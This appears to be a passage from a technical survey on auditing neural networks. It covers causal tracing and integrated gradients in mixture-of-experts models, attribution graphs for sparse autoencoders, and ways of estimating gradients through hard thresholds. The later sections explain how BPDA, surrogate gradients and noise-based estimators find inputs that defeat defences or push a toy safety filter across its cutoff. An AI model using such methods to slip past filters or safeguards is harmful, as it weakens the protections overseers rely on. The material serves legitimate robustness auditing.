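An auditor can't tell which expert mattered from a successful patch on a whole mixture-of-experts layer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used frozen selection to identify the expert in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. For example, with the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured the gap between the logits for "Virginia" and a wrong answer, "Milan", where a logit is the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. They then added noise to the numbers that represent the subject, which reduced the gap, and restored parts of the clean run at the last token of the prompt.

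One layer and one expert per model were chosen using 128 facts, then tested on another 128. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole output of layer 44 moved the preference back by 0.90 logit units on average. Restoring a single expert's contribution moved it back by 0.46, or 51.4% as much. That 0.46 shift was 0.40 larger than the shift from restoring other selected experts in the same layer. However, the patch never made the correct answer the model's first choice.

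Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of eight experts, gave a different result. The chosen expert restored only 0.10 units, 0.18 less than other selected experts in its layer. But the pair selected by the router did better than random pairs by 0.30. Patching the whole layer worked, but an auditor who blamed or credited one expert in that layer would have been wrong.

Lu and colleagues measured an expert's effect by subtracting its contribution from the layer's output. They didn't choose a substitute or rescale the remaining weights, so they caution that their results don't describe natural rerouting. If a developer deleted the expert in Qwen3, the router would select the ninth-ranked expert instead, and the loss could be larger or smaller than 0.46.

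### Integrated gradients on OLMoE

Nguyen tested how badly expert switching breaks the completeness of integrated gradients in OLMoE. The model answered 60 questions from a public dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Integrated gradients divided each generated token's logit among the earlier tokens. The path ran from a blank input, with all the numbers representing the tokens set to zero, to the real input.

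Nguyen then computed the share of the change that the credits failed to explain:

$$\text{residual} = \frac{\sum_t \big|\sum_i A_i^{(t)} - \Delta f_t\big|}{\sum_t |\Delta f_t|},$$

where $A_i^{(t)}$ is the credit to input $i$ for generated token $t$, and $\Delta f_t$ is the total change in that token's logit. The residual is 0 if the credits add up perfectly, and it can exceed 100% if they overshoot.

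When the routers selected experts afresh at every point on the path, the median residual was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the selection was frozen to the experts used for the real input, the median was 37% with 50 points and fell steadily to 17% with 200. Freezing gave a smaller residual on all 60 questions with 50 points and on 57 with 200. Pilot runs on Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE showed broadly the same pattern.

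These figures suggest that expert switching contributes to the residual, but they don't measure the size of the jumps. In theory, the residual with free selection should settle at a fixed value as the number of points grows, but it was still changing at 200 points. The 17% that remained with frozen selection may come from using too few points or from the model's low-precision (bf16) arithmetic. A programming error is unlikely, because Nguyen's software gave nearly exact totals on a linear model.

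Freezing also changes what the credits explain. At the blank end of the path, the frozen model uses experts that its routers chose for a real question, which OLMoE would never do by itself. Better totals therefore don't make the frozen model's credits a better account of how the unrestricted model behaves between the blank input and the question.

The credits were still useful for ranking tokens. In a deletion test, the auditor removes the highest-ranked tokens first and measures how far the logit falls. The integrated-gradients order did better than random orders for 91% of the generated tokens in this test, and for 78% in the reverse test, which adds tokens back. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with the quality of the ranking (−0.26 and −0.22). Random order is a weak baseline, so these results support using the ranking to decide which tokens to test first, but not treating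 the credits as the sizes of the tokens' effects.

Nguyen also observes that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only complete methods, so it no longer applies to integrated gradients, which is not complete here. This doesn't make the credits better at predicting the effect of a change, so their predictions still need a direct test.

### Replacing experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4

Xu and colleagues tested such predictions. They gave 158 difficult multiple-choice questions to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which select eight experts per layer from pools of 256 and 128, respectively. At the last token of the question, they replaced one selected expert with a high-scoring unselected one, in up to three chosen layers at once. They then measured the change in the gap between the correct answer's logit and that of its strongest competitor in the original run.

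Xu and colleagues' main baseline was a smooth estimate, which gradually blends the old expert's output into the new one's. It adds up slopes at five points along the way and includes the second-order correction described earlier. The routers choose experts again at each point. On 24 of the questions, they compared this estimate with real runs of 32 combinations of replacements, once with later experts free and once with them frozen.

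| | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, frozen | Gemma4, free | Gemma4, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the true effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Average error of the smooth estimate | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Share of the five largest effects found | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Freezing the later experts reduced the smooth estimate's error by a factor of about 220 in Qwen3.6 and 88 in Gemma4, and the error fell on every question. The effects kept more than 90% of their average size, but individual effects changed a lot. For the same replacement, the results with free and frozen experts differed by an average of 0.058 in Qwen3.6 and 0.123 in Gemma4, which is almost the same size as the smooth estimate's errors. In both models, the estimate predicted the frozen results almost perfectly, and nearly all of its error came from using those predictions for the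 free results.

Later layers changed their experts in 91.5% of the combinations in Qwen3.6 (in about three layers) and 83.5% in Gemma4 (in about two). The extra derivative steps mentioned in the first section barely helped. On a subset of eight combinations per question, going from five steps to 20 reduced the error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.11515 to 0.11344 in Gemma4.

A switch doesn't have to make the output worse. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that routers chose in four models with other sets of the same size. The routers chose well on tokens the model predicted confidently, but better sets were available on uncertain tokens. An auditor should therefore measure what a switch does to the output before treating it as damage.

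### A correction for later expert choices

Xu and colleagues' correction estimates the effect of switching without running the changed model. It works as follows:

1. Run the original question once and record every router's scores and the outputs of all candidate experts, including the unselected ones.
2. Use derivatives to estimate how the replacement shifts the next router's scores.
3. Apply that router's own selection rule to the shifted scores. Use the recorded outputs of the newly selected experts to estimate the effect on later routers and on the final logits, and continue layer by layer.
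4. Repeat the calculation with the original experts frozen, and subtract the second result from the first.

The prediction adds this difference to a one-step smooth estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{\text{smooth}} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{frozen}}.$$

The subtraction removes the smooth part of the response, which would otherwise count twice. The formula uses no measured results from changed models. Its main weakness is that the recorded outputs come from the original run, and an expert's output may be quite different after a large change.

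Across all 158 questions, the correction reduced the five-step estimate's average error by 60% to 63% in Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% in Gemma4. When each method had to pick five of the 32 combinations for further testing, the correction found 79.2% of the true top five in Qwen3.6, against 63.3% for the five-step estimate, and 83.3% against 78.3% in Gemma4. Random picks would find 15.6%. The gain in Qwen3.6 was 15.8 percentage points with a standard error of 6.5, so it is probably real. The gain in Gemma4 was 5.0 points with a standard error of 4.5, which could easily be chance.

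Even when the effects of single replacements were measured directly, adding them together found only 69.2% of the top five combinations in Qwen3.6 and 76.7% in Gemma4. Two replacements can together push a later router across a boundary that neither would cross alone, and a sum of their separate effects misses this.

The main experiments used 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier runs in bf16, on the 56 questions from one of the three datasets, the correction lowered the error by 6% in Qwen3.6 and 14% in Gemma4. On the same questions in 32-bit arithmetic, it lowered the error by 60% and 47% respectively. Auditors often have to test models in 16-bit formats, so the smaller gains may be closer to what they see.

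### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders involve a similar selection, but the auditor adds it. The activation, which is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer, is hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of a few features, each of which is a fixed direction that training has found. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it appears. The calculation has four steps:

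1. An encoder gives every feature a score.
2. A selection rule, such as TopK or JumpReLU, decides which features count.
3. The kept scores become coefficients, and all other coefficients are zero.
4. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds the results.

The sum only approximates the activation, and the difference between them is the reconstruction residual. In one public pair of autoencoders for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, each autoencoder selects 16 of 32,768 features per token. The residual contains 12.5% of the variance at layer 3 and 14.8% at layer 4.

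An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs for models at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with JumpReLU features, to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward networks. For each prompt, they replaced the networks with these features and added error terms so that every value matched the original model exactly. They also froze the factors that rescale activations and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

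After these steps, a feature's score depends linearly on the features before it. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's coefficient and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's score with respect to it. The edges into a feature add up to its score. A graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG", the graph contained paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters.

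These graphs show only features that were active in the original run, which can hide the cause of a behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer", so an auditor who wants to explain a made-up answer needs to know why an inactive feature stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active, meaning that setting one other feature to zero would activate them.

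"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" tested its attribution graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. The substitute model predicted changes in roughly the right direction one layer later, but its errors compounded over further layers. The interventions also kept attention patterns frozen, so they don't show how the unrestricted model would respond.

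### Selecting features again after a change

Setting one feature to zero at an early layer shifts the scores of all features at the next layer. With a TopK rule, this may change which features are selected. For example, if the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 with $k = 2$, an ablation that lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.05 causes the third feature to replace the second in the selection.

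| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients before | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores after | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Predicted with the original selection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| True coefficients after | 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

Two coefficients move by more than 0.5, even though no score moves by more than 0.1. A standard attribution graph misses both jumps because it adds the predicted changes only to the features that were already selected.

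Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, proposes the margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to every score and then applies the TopK rule again:

$$\hat z_{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat z_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

Here $p$ stands for the scores, $z$ for the coefficients, $\widehat{\Delta p}$ for the score changes that the derivatives predict, and $P$ for a mask that keeps only the originally selected features. The margin graph is exact if the part of the model between the two autoencoders responds linearly to the intervention, and otherwise its errors come from the curvature of that response.

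Li tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on small Pythia models. Zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection of features in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in coefficients. Even when Li reduced a feature by only a tenth, the selection changed in 19% to 25% of cases.

In a pair of autoencoders that used ReLU instead of TopK, zeroing a feature still moved some other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the change. Their share was small because a ReLU coefficient grows gradually from zero, while a coefficient that enters a TopK selection jumps from zero to near the cutoff.

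Li scored each prediction by the length of its error divided by the length of the true change, so 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1. On the Pythia-70M pair for layers 3 and 4, the median error after zeroing one feature fell from 0.739 with the standard graph to 0.121 with the margin graph. Comparing each new score with the old cutoff gave a median error of 0.516 across three intervention strengths, while selecting the features again gave 0.033. The cutoff moves when other features' scores change, so the auditor has to rank all the features again.

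The margin graph's advantage over the standard graph shrinks when the auditor removes many features together, because curvature then matters more. With all 16 selected features removed from the same pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly higher than the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients with five points, followed by a new selection, reduced the error to 0.124.

Li also derived a rule for which predictions to trust. It accepts a feature's predicted state, selected or unselected, only if its predicted margin is larger than an estimated bound on the curvature error. For changes to single features, the rule accepted 59% to 87% of predicted states, and none of the roughly 668 million accepted states was wrong. Most of these were unselected features, many of which were easy to predict because they were far from the cutoff. The rule accepted 32% to 57% of the features that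 the graph predicted as selected. Because the rule estimates the curvature from three points, these results are strong evidence that it is reliable but don't prove it.

### Why better coefficients predicted the output less accurately

Auditors usually care about features because of their effect on the output. Li therefore wrote the predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M at layer 4 and ran the rest of the model. The task was to choose the correct verb form after phrases such as "The author near the cabinets". For 4,893 interventions with a noticeable effect, Li compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the change the original intervention caused.

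| Coefficients written into the model | Average error in logit units |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change at all. Even the exact coefficients produced almost the same error, so the problem is how the test puts coefficients back into the model. The test updates the features but keeps the old reconstruction residual.

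Correcting the feature coefficients but not the residual can make the predicted activation less accurate. Suppose an autoencoder has two features, which point along the two axes, and selects only the one with the higher score. The activation (0.52, 0.50) gives feature 1 a coefficient of 0.52 and leaves a residual of (0, 0.50). An intervention then moves the activation to (0.50, 0.52), so feature 2 replaces feature 1 with a coefficient of 0.52, and the true residual becomes (0.50, 0). If the auditor writes in the correct new coefficients but keeps the old residual, the activation becomes (0, 1.02), which is far from (0.50, 0.52). The standard graph wrongly keeps feature 1 and lowers its coefficient to 0.50, but combining this with the old residual gives (0.50, 0.50), which is almost right.

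When one feature replaces another, the decoded sum jumps but the activation moves only a little, because a change in the residual (the activation minus the decoded sum) cancels most of the jump. In the public TopK autoencoders, the change in the decoded sum from features entering and leaving was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the activation. An auditor who leaves out the residual's change therefore feeds the model an activation that the intervention never produced.

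The same problem affects predictions across several layers. When Li converted predicted coefficients back into an activation at a middle layer and continued from there, the error two layers later was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. The error was 0.053 when Li carried the derivative through both layers in the activation itself and selected features only at the end.

The output test covers one pair of autoencoders and one task. Li dropped a planned second task because Pythia-70M answered only 44% of its trial prompts correctly. Still, the result with exact coefficients doesn't depend on the quality of either graph, so other tests that keep an old residual could have the same fault. The margin graph remains the better tool for predicting which features an intervention turns on or off. The auditor should run the model with the intervention applied to learn how the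 output changes.

### The cost of rerunning the model

Direct runs were also faster in most of the settings the two studies timed. Xu and colleagues timed 32 combinations of replacements for one question. For the Pythia-70M pair, Li timed the calculation of new coefficients at one token, which requires rerunning only the part of the model between the two autoencoders.

| Setting | Correction | Direct rerun |
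|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 32 combinations, A100 graphics processor | about 112 s | 2.33 s |
| Gemma4, 32 combinations, A100 | about 80 s | 2.10 s |
| Pythia-70M pair, 48 interventions, A100 | 10.3 ms | 2.93 ms |
| Pythia-70M pair, 48 interventions, Apple M4 | 33.1 ms | 29.1 ms |
| Pythia-70M pair, 192 interventions, Apple M4 | 41.1 ms | 58.3 ms |

For the experts, the correction needs about 67 to 69 seconds of preparation per question, then a second-derivative calculation for each combination. In Qwen3.6, that calculation alone takes about 1.4 seconds per combination, while a direct run takes 0.07. Testing more combinations therefore can't make up for the preparation time. For the features, the margin graph reuses its derivatives, so its disadvantage shrinks as the number of interventions grows. On the Apple M4, a laptop-class processor, it became faster than direct reruns at 192 interventions.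 On the A100, it was still slower at 768, the largest number Li tried.

A prediction could still save time when the list of candidates is very long. Xu and colleagues' design allows 48 replacements or none in each of three layers, giving 117,649 combinations per question. Running them all in Qwen3.6 would take about 2.4 hours. The part of the correction that follows later expert choices needs no new derivatives after the preparation, so an auditor could use it alone to shorten the list and then run the best candidates. On the 32-combination test, this part alone found 71.7% of the top five in Qwen3.6, more than the five-step estimate, but only 65.0% in Gemma4, less than the five-step estimate. An auditor should therefore first check it against direct runs on a random sample from the model being audited.

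## Getting a usable gradient from stand-ins or added noise

The corrections and reruns in the previous section test changes that the auditor has already chosen. To find a change that makes a system fail, the auditor needs a direction in which to move the input, and the exact gradient of a hard threshold doesn't provide one. Some researchers get a direction by replacing the threshold with a smooth stand-in when they compute the gradient. Others add random noise to the input and measure how the average output responds.

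An auditor who can read the score behind a final cutoff needs neither a stand-in nor added noise, because the score has its own gradient. These methods are useful when thresholds lie deeper inside the system, or when the system returns only decisions.

### The straight-through estimator and BPDA

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The program runs the real threshold in the forward pass, then uses 1 as the threshold's derivative in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named this the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). For the toy filter's decision, the estimator gives (0.6, 0.4), which is the gradient of the score and points in the right direction.

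Bengio and colleagues note that the estimator is biased, and that its sign is guaranteed to be right only for a single layer. Even a single threshold can cause an error if the next step is strongly curved. Suppose that step computes $(D - 0.6)^2$, which is 0.16 for a blocked request ($D = 1$) and 0.36 for an allowed one ($D = 0$). The slope at $D = 1$ is 0.8, so the estimator predicts that lowering the score will lower the output. In fact, the output stays at 0.16 until the score falls below the cutoff, then jumps to 0.36.

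The identity can also be too crude for thresholds in the middle of a network. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) used it in the hidden layer of a network whose neurons switch on at random, and test accuracy stayed below about 93%. A different estimator in that layer raised accuracy above 98%. An audit should also record the estimator's exact formula, because the name "straight-through" is ambiguous. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some researchers use it for the identity and others for an estimator derived from a probability model of neurons that switch on at random.

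Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, allows any smooth stand-in. This is the technique that defeated thermometer encoding in 2018, and it has three steps:

1. Choose a smooth function that stays close to the hard step.
2. Run the system forwards with the real hard step, so that every later part receives the values it would normally get.
3. Run the backward pass with the derivative of the smooth function in place of the hard step's derivative.

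Athalye and colleagues used the identity function as a stand-in for defences that round pixels to fewer bits or compress the image as a JPEG, since both leave the image almost unchanged. For each bit of the thermometer encoding, they used a function that stays at 0 up to the bit's limit and then rises in step with the pixel value. On a network with this encoding but without adversarial training, accuracy was 50% under the developers' own attack and 0% under BPDA, with the same limit on changes. The search often needs more steps than usual because each step is slightly wrong.

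Keeping the real step in the forward pass matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against a defence that cleans images with a generative model. A majority vote among three filters shows how this can happen. If sigmoids replace the three cutoffs, the votes might be 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35. They total 1.45, less than the 1.5 needed for a majority, so the softened system allows the request. The real votes are 1, 1 and 0, so the real system blocks it. A search on the softened system would stop there and report a failure that does not exist.

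### How steep the stand-in should be

A sigmoid of adjustable steepness $\beta$ is a common stand-in for a cutoff. For the toy filter, its gradient is

$$\beta\,q\,(1-q)\cdot(0.6,\ 0.4), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-0.5)}}.$$

At (1, 0.5), where the score is 0.3 above the cutoff, the gradient depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Steepness $\beta$ | Gradient at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.15, 0.10) |
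| 5 | (0.45, 0.30) |
| 10 | (0.27, 0.18) |
| 20 | (0.03, 0.02) |
| 100 | about (0.000000000006, 0.000000000004) |

A steeper sigmoid matches the cutoff more closely, but its slope is useful over a narrower range around the cutoff. At steepness 100, a program using 32-bit numbers rounds $q$ to exactly 1 and returns a gradient of exactly zero, which is no more help to the auditor than the gradient of the original cutoff.

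With a single threshold, the stand-in's steepness changes only the gradient's length, and a search can correct for that by rescaling its steps. With several thresholds, steepness also changes the gradient's direction. Suppose one threshold is 0.1 away and another is 0.3 away. At steepness 5, the stand-in for the nearer threshold has about 1.6 times the slope of the other. At steepness 50, it has more than 20,000 times the slope, so the farther threshold contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

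Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the steepness during the search. In a spiking network, each neuron adds up its incoming signals and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. For a stand-in with derivative $g$, normalised so that its total area is 1, they measure how far the gradient has vanished at a distance $u$ from the threshold by

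$$G(u) = \int_{-|u|}^{|u|} g(t)\,dt,$$

the share of the stand-in's rise that lies closer to the threshold than the current value does. A value near 1 means that almost no slope remains. For the toy filter at (1, 0.5), $G$ is about 0.91 at steepness 10 and practically 1 at steepness 100.

Their method keeps a running average of each neuron's distance from its threshold and makes the steepness inversely proportional to it. Holding $G$ at 0.87, their illustrative value, would require a steepness of about 9 at (1, 0.5) and about 27 once the search had brought the score within 0.1 of the cutoff. The stand-in therefore stays wide enough to give a direction and becomes more accurate as the search nears the cutoff.

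Wang and colleagues report much higher attack success rates against several types of spiking network, and conclude that earlier tests significantly overestimated these networks' robustness. Part of the gain comes from a new rule for setting step sizes, since standard attacks had not converged after hundreds of steps.

Stand-ins that work well in training may not be good enough for an attack. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) notes that training tolerates stand-ins of different shapes, but an attack with a badly estimated gradient can make a weak model look robust. The system's depth also matters, because a stand-in with a shallower slope carries the gradient through more layers, according to *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). An auditor should try stand-ins with several shapes and slopes, and count an input as vulnerable if any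 of them leads to a failure.

### How developers train JumpReLU thresholds

JumpReLU sparse autoencoders show when a very narrow stand-in works. A JumpReLU unit outputs $z$ if $z$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. The developers want training to choose $\theta$ for each feature. In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature. For any one token, moving $\theta$ slightly changes neither term unless $z$ equals $\theta$ exactly, so the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero everywhere else.

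They supply a pseudo-derivative inside a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. When $\theta$ rises past $z$, the unit's output drops by $\theta$ and the number of active features drops by 1. Spreading these two drops evenly over the window gives

$$\text{slope of the output} = -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{slope of the count} = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad \text{if } |z-\theta| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

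and both slopes are zero outside the window.

This works because training needs the gradient of the average loss over many tokens, and the average changes smoothly even though each token's loss does not. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the true gradient as

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial\theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I \mid z = \theta] - \lambda\big)\,p(\theta),$$

where $I$ is the extra reconstruction error from switching the feature off, and $p(\theta)$ is the density of values at the threshold. They prove that averaging the pseudo-derivatives over a batch amounts to estimating this expression with a standard method for estimating densities.

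Suppose a batch contains 1,000 values of $z$, and 20 of them fall in a window 0.1 wide around the threshold $\theta$. The estimated density is 20/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.2, so raising $\theta$ by 0.01 would switch the feature off for about 0.2% of tokens. If switching it off adds less than $\lambda$ to the reconstruction error on average, training raises the threshold; otherwise, training lowers it.

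A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy, and one that is too wide makes it biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked well across layers, after scaling the activations so that their mean square was 1. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used the same width in *Resurrecting the Salmon* for autoencoders trained on medical text. At the density in the example, a window that narrow would include only one value in every 5,000. This is enough for training because it runs over so many tokens, 8 billion in the original experiments.

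An auditor who examines one request has only one value to work with. The request (1, 0.5) lies 0.3 from the cutoff, so a window of 0.001 gives it a gradient of zero. In addition, the pseudo-derivative applies to the threshold $\theta$, not the value $z$, so the training code doesn't show an auditor how the input affects the unit.

Auditors can still use the same estimate to predict how the overall block rate would change with a new cutoff. If 10% of real requests score within 0.05 of the toy filter's cutoff, as in the earlier example, raising the cutoff by 0.01 would let through about another 1% of all requests.

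### Gumbel-softmax for selections

A sigmoid suits a yes-or-no threshold. For a choice among several items, such as a router's choice of expert, researchers often use the Gumbel-softmax, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced. It adds a random number $G_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each score $z_i$, then applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{(z_i+G_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+G_j)/\tau}}.$$

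As $\tau$ approaches 0, the result approaches a hard choice of the item with the highest noisy score. The noise makes each item win with exactly the probability that an ordinary softmax gives it. The straight-through version makes the hard choice in the forward pass and differentiates the soft one in the backward pass. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature $\tau$ reduces the bias of this gradient but makes it vary more from one draw to the next.

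In the earlier example, a router chose between expert A (score 1.0, output 1) and expert B (score 0.9, output 5). When the selected expert always has a weight of 1, the ordinary gradient with respect to B's score is zero. With Gumbel noise, the router picks B in 47.5% of draws, so the average output is 2.9, and the gradient of that average with respect to B's score is about +1.0. The sign is correct, since raising B's score raises the output, but the gradient doesn't give the size of the jump from 1 to 5. The backward pass also requires the output of the expert that the router did not choose, so the program has to run both.

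The noise has to be on the same scale as the router's margins. Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is 16 to 27 times the median margins that Felicio measured in OLMoE and Qwen3. Averaging over noise that large amounts to analyzing a router that chooses almost at random among its leading candidates.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, show that too much noise can disrupt feature selection. They trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model and added Gaussian noise before a top-k selection of 256 features out of 2,048. Even the smallest noise their design allowed was 80 to 540 times as large as the typical gap at the cutoff. In one trained model, the selections from two runs on the same token had an overlap of 0.109, compared with 0.067 expected from unrelated random selections. With the largest noise, a JumpReLU version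 kept only 122 features on average, although its training target was 256. An auditor should therefore measure the margins first and start with noise of a similar size.

### The averaged objective

The second route leaves every threshold in place and changes the question. Instead of the output $f(x)$ for one input, the auditor considers its average over random perturbations $w$:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[f(x+w)\big].$$

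With Gaussian noise, $F$ is smooth even where $f$ jumps, because moving $x$ gradually changes the share of noisy copies that land on each side of the threshold. For the toy filter, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on each input gives the score a standard deviation of 0.18. At (1, 0.5), the filter blocks a noisy copy with probability 0.952, and the gradient of that probability is about (0.33, 0.22).

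These figures are close to those of the sigmoid with steepness 10, which has a value of 0.953 and a gradient of (0.27, 0.18), because that sigmoid is exactly the probability of a block when the noise on the score follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 0.18. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* makes the general point that a stand-in gradient approximates the true gradient of a noisy network. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives its stand-in from noise, as the average result of nudging a neuron up and down by random amounts. Choosing a stand-in's steepness is therefore much the same as choosing an amount of noise.

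An auditor needs access to the system's internals to use a stand-in, but can estimate the gradient of $F$ from outputs alone.

### Two ways to estimate the averaged gradient

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compared two estimators of the gradient of $F$ for robot control, where collisions and friction create jumps. The first-order estimator averages exact gradients over $N$ noisy copies. The output-based one, which they call zeroth-order, uses only the outputs:

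$$\hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla f(x+w_i), \qquad \hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(f(x+w_i)-b\big)\,w_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input, and $b$ is a constant, usually the output without noise. When $f$ is continuous and reasonably well behaved, both estimators are correct on average.

When the function has a jump, only the output-based estimator is correct on average. Suh and colleagues use the Heaviside function as an example, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise. Its average under Gaussian noise is a smooth S-shaped curve with a positive slope everywhere. But every noisy copy of the input lands on a flat part of the function, where the exact gradient is 0. The first-order estimate averages these gradients, so it is 0 for any number of copies. Its measured variance is also 0, so an auditor who judged the estimate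 by the agreement among samples would be fully confident in it, even though it is wrong.

The output-based estimate works because it compares outputs on the two sides of the jump. For the toy filter at (1, 0.5), with $b = 1$, blocked copies contribute nothing. About 48 copies in 1,000 pass, and their perturbations mostly point towards lower values of both inputs. For each of these copies, $f(x+w_i) - b$ is −1, so the formula reverses its perturbation. The estimate therefore points towards higher values of both inputs, where the filter is more likely to block.

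With 1,000 copies, the estimate for $x_1$ has a standard error of about 0.05, and the true value is 0.33. Without the constant $b$, the auditor would need about five times as many copies to get the same accuracy.

This method needs more runs as the number of inputs grows. For a single output that never exceeds $B$ in size, Suh and colleagues' bound on the total variance is $B^2 n/(N\sigma^2)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. An image with 150,000 values therefore needs 75,000 times as many runs as the toy filter to guarantee the same total error. The bound doesn't depend on how steep the function is, which is an advantage near a threshold.

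### Empirical bias

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the first-order estimator correct on average, but its estimate may still be wrong in practice. Suppose the toy filter's output rises from 0 to 1 over a score range 0.01 wide, centred on the cutoff. With the same noise, about one copy in 180 lands on the ramp, where the gradient is (60, 40), and all the others have a gradient of 0.

The long-run average is again about (0.33, 0.22). In a batch of 50 copies, however, there is a 76% chance that none lands on the ramp, in which case the gradient estimate and its sample variance are both zero. If exactly one copy lands there, the estimate is (1.2, 0.8), 3.6 times too large.

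Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. The estimator is unbiased in theory, but most batches of practical size give estimates that look precise but are wrong. As the ramp narrows, the true variance grows in proportion to one over the ramp's width, while the variance measured in a typical batch shrinks to zero. Making the ramp match the threshold more closely therefore makes the problem worse.

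In one of their experiments, a moving ball strikes a pivoting bar and should transfer as much momentum as possible. The search with exact gradients failed rather than just progressing slowly. It moved past the point where the ball starts to miss the bar and never recovered. The output-based search settled at a safe distance from that point.

### Combining the two estimates

Exact gradients are still less noisy in smooth regions, so Suh and colleagues combine the two:

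$$\hat g_\alpha = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0.$$

The usual choice of $\alpha$ weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its measured variance. This rule fails at a jump, because the exact gradients have a measured variance of 0 and so receive all the weight.

The safeguard is a limit $\gamma$ on the total error. Let $B$ now be the distance between the two estimates, and let $\epsilon$ be a confidence bound on the error of the output-based one. The method lowers $\alpha$ until $\epsilon + \alpha B$ is at most $\gamma$. For the toy filter's decision, $B$ is about 0.40. If $\gamma$ is 0.10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.125, and at that value the combined gradient is (0.29, 0.19) instead of zero. If $\epsilon$ exceeds $\gamma$, the method uses only the output-based estimate.

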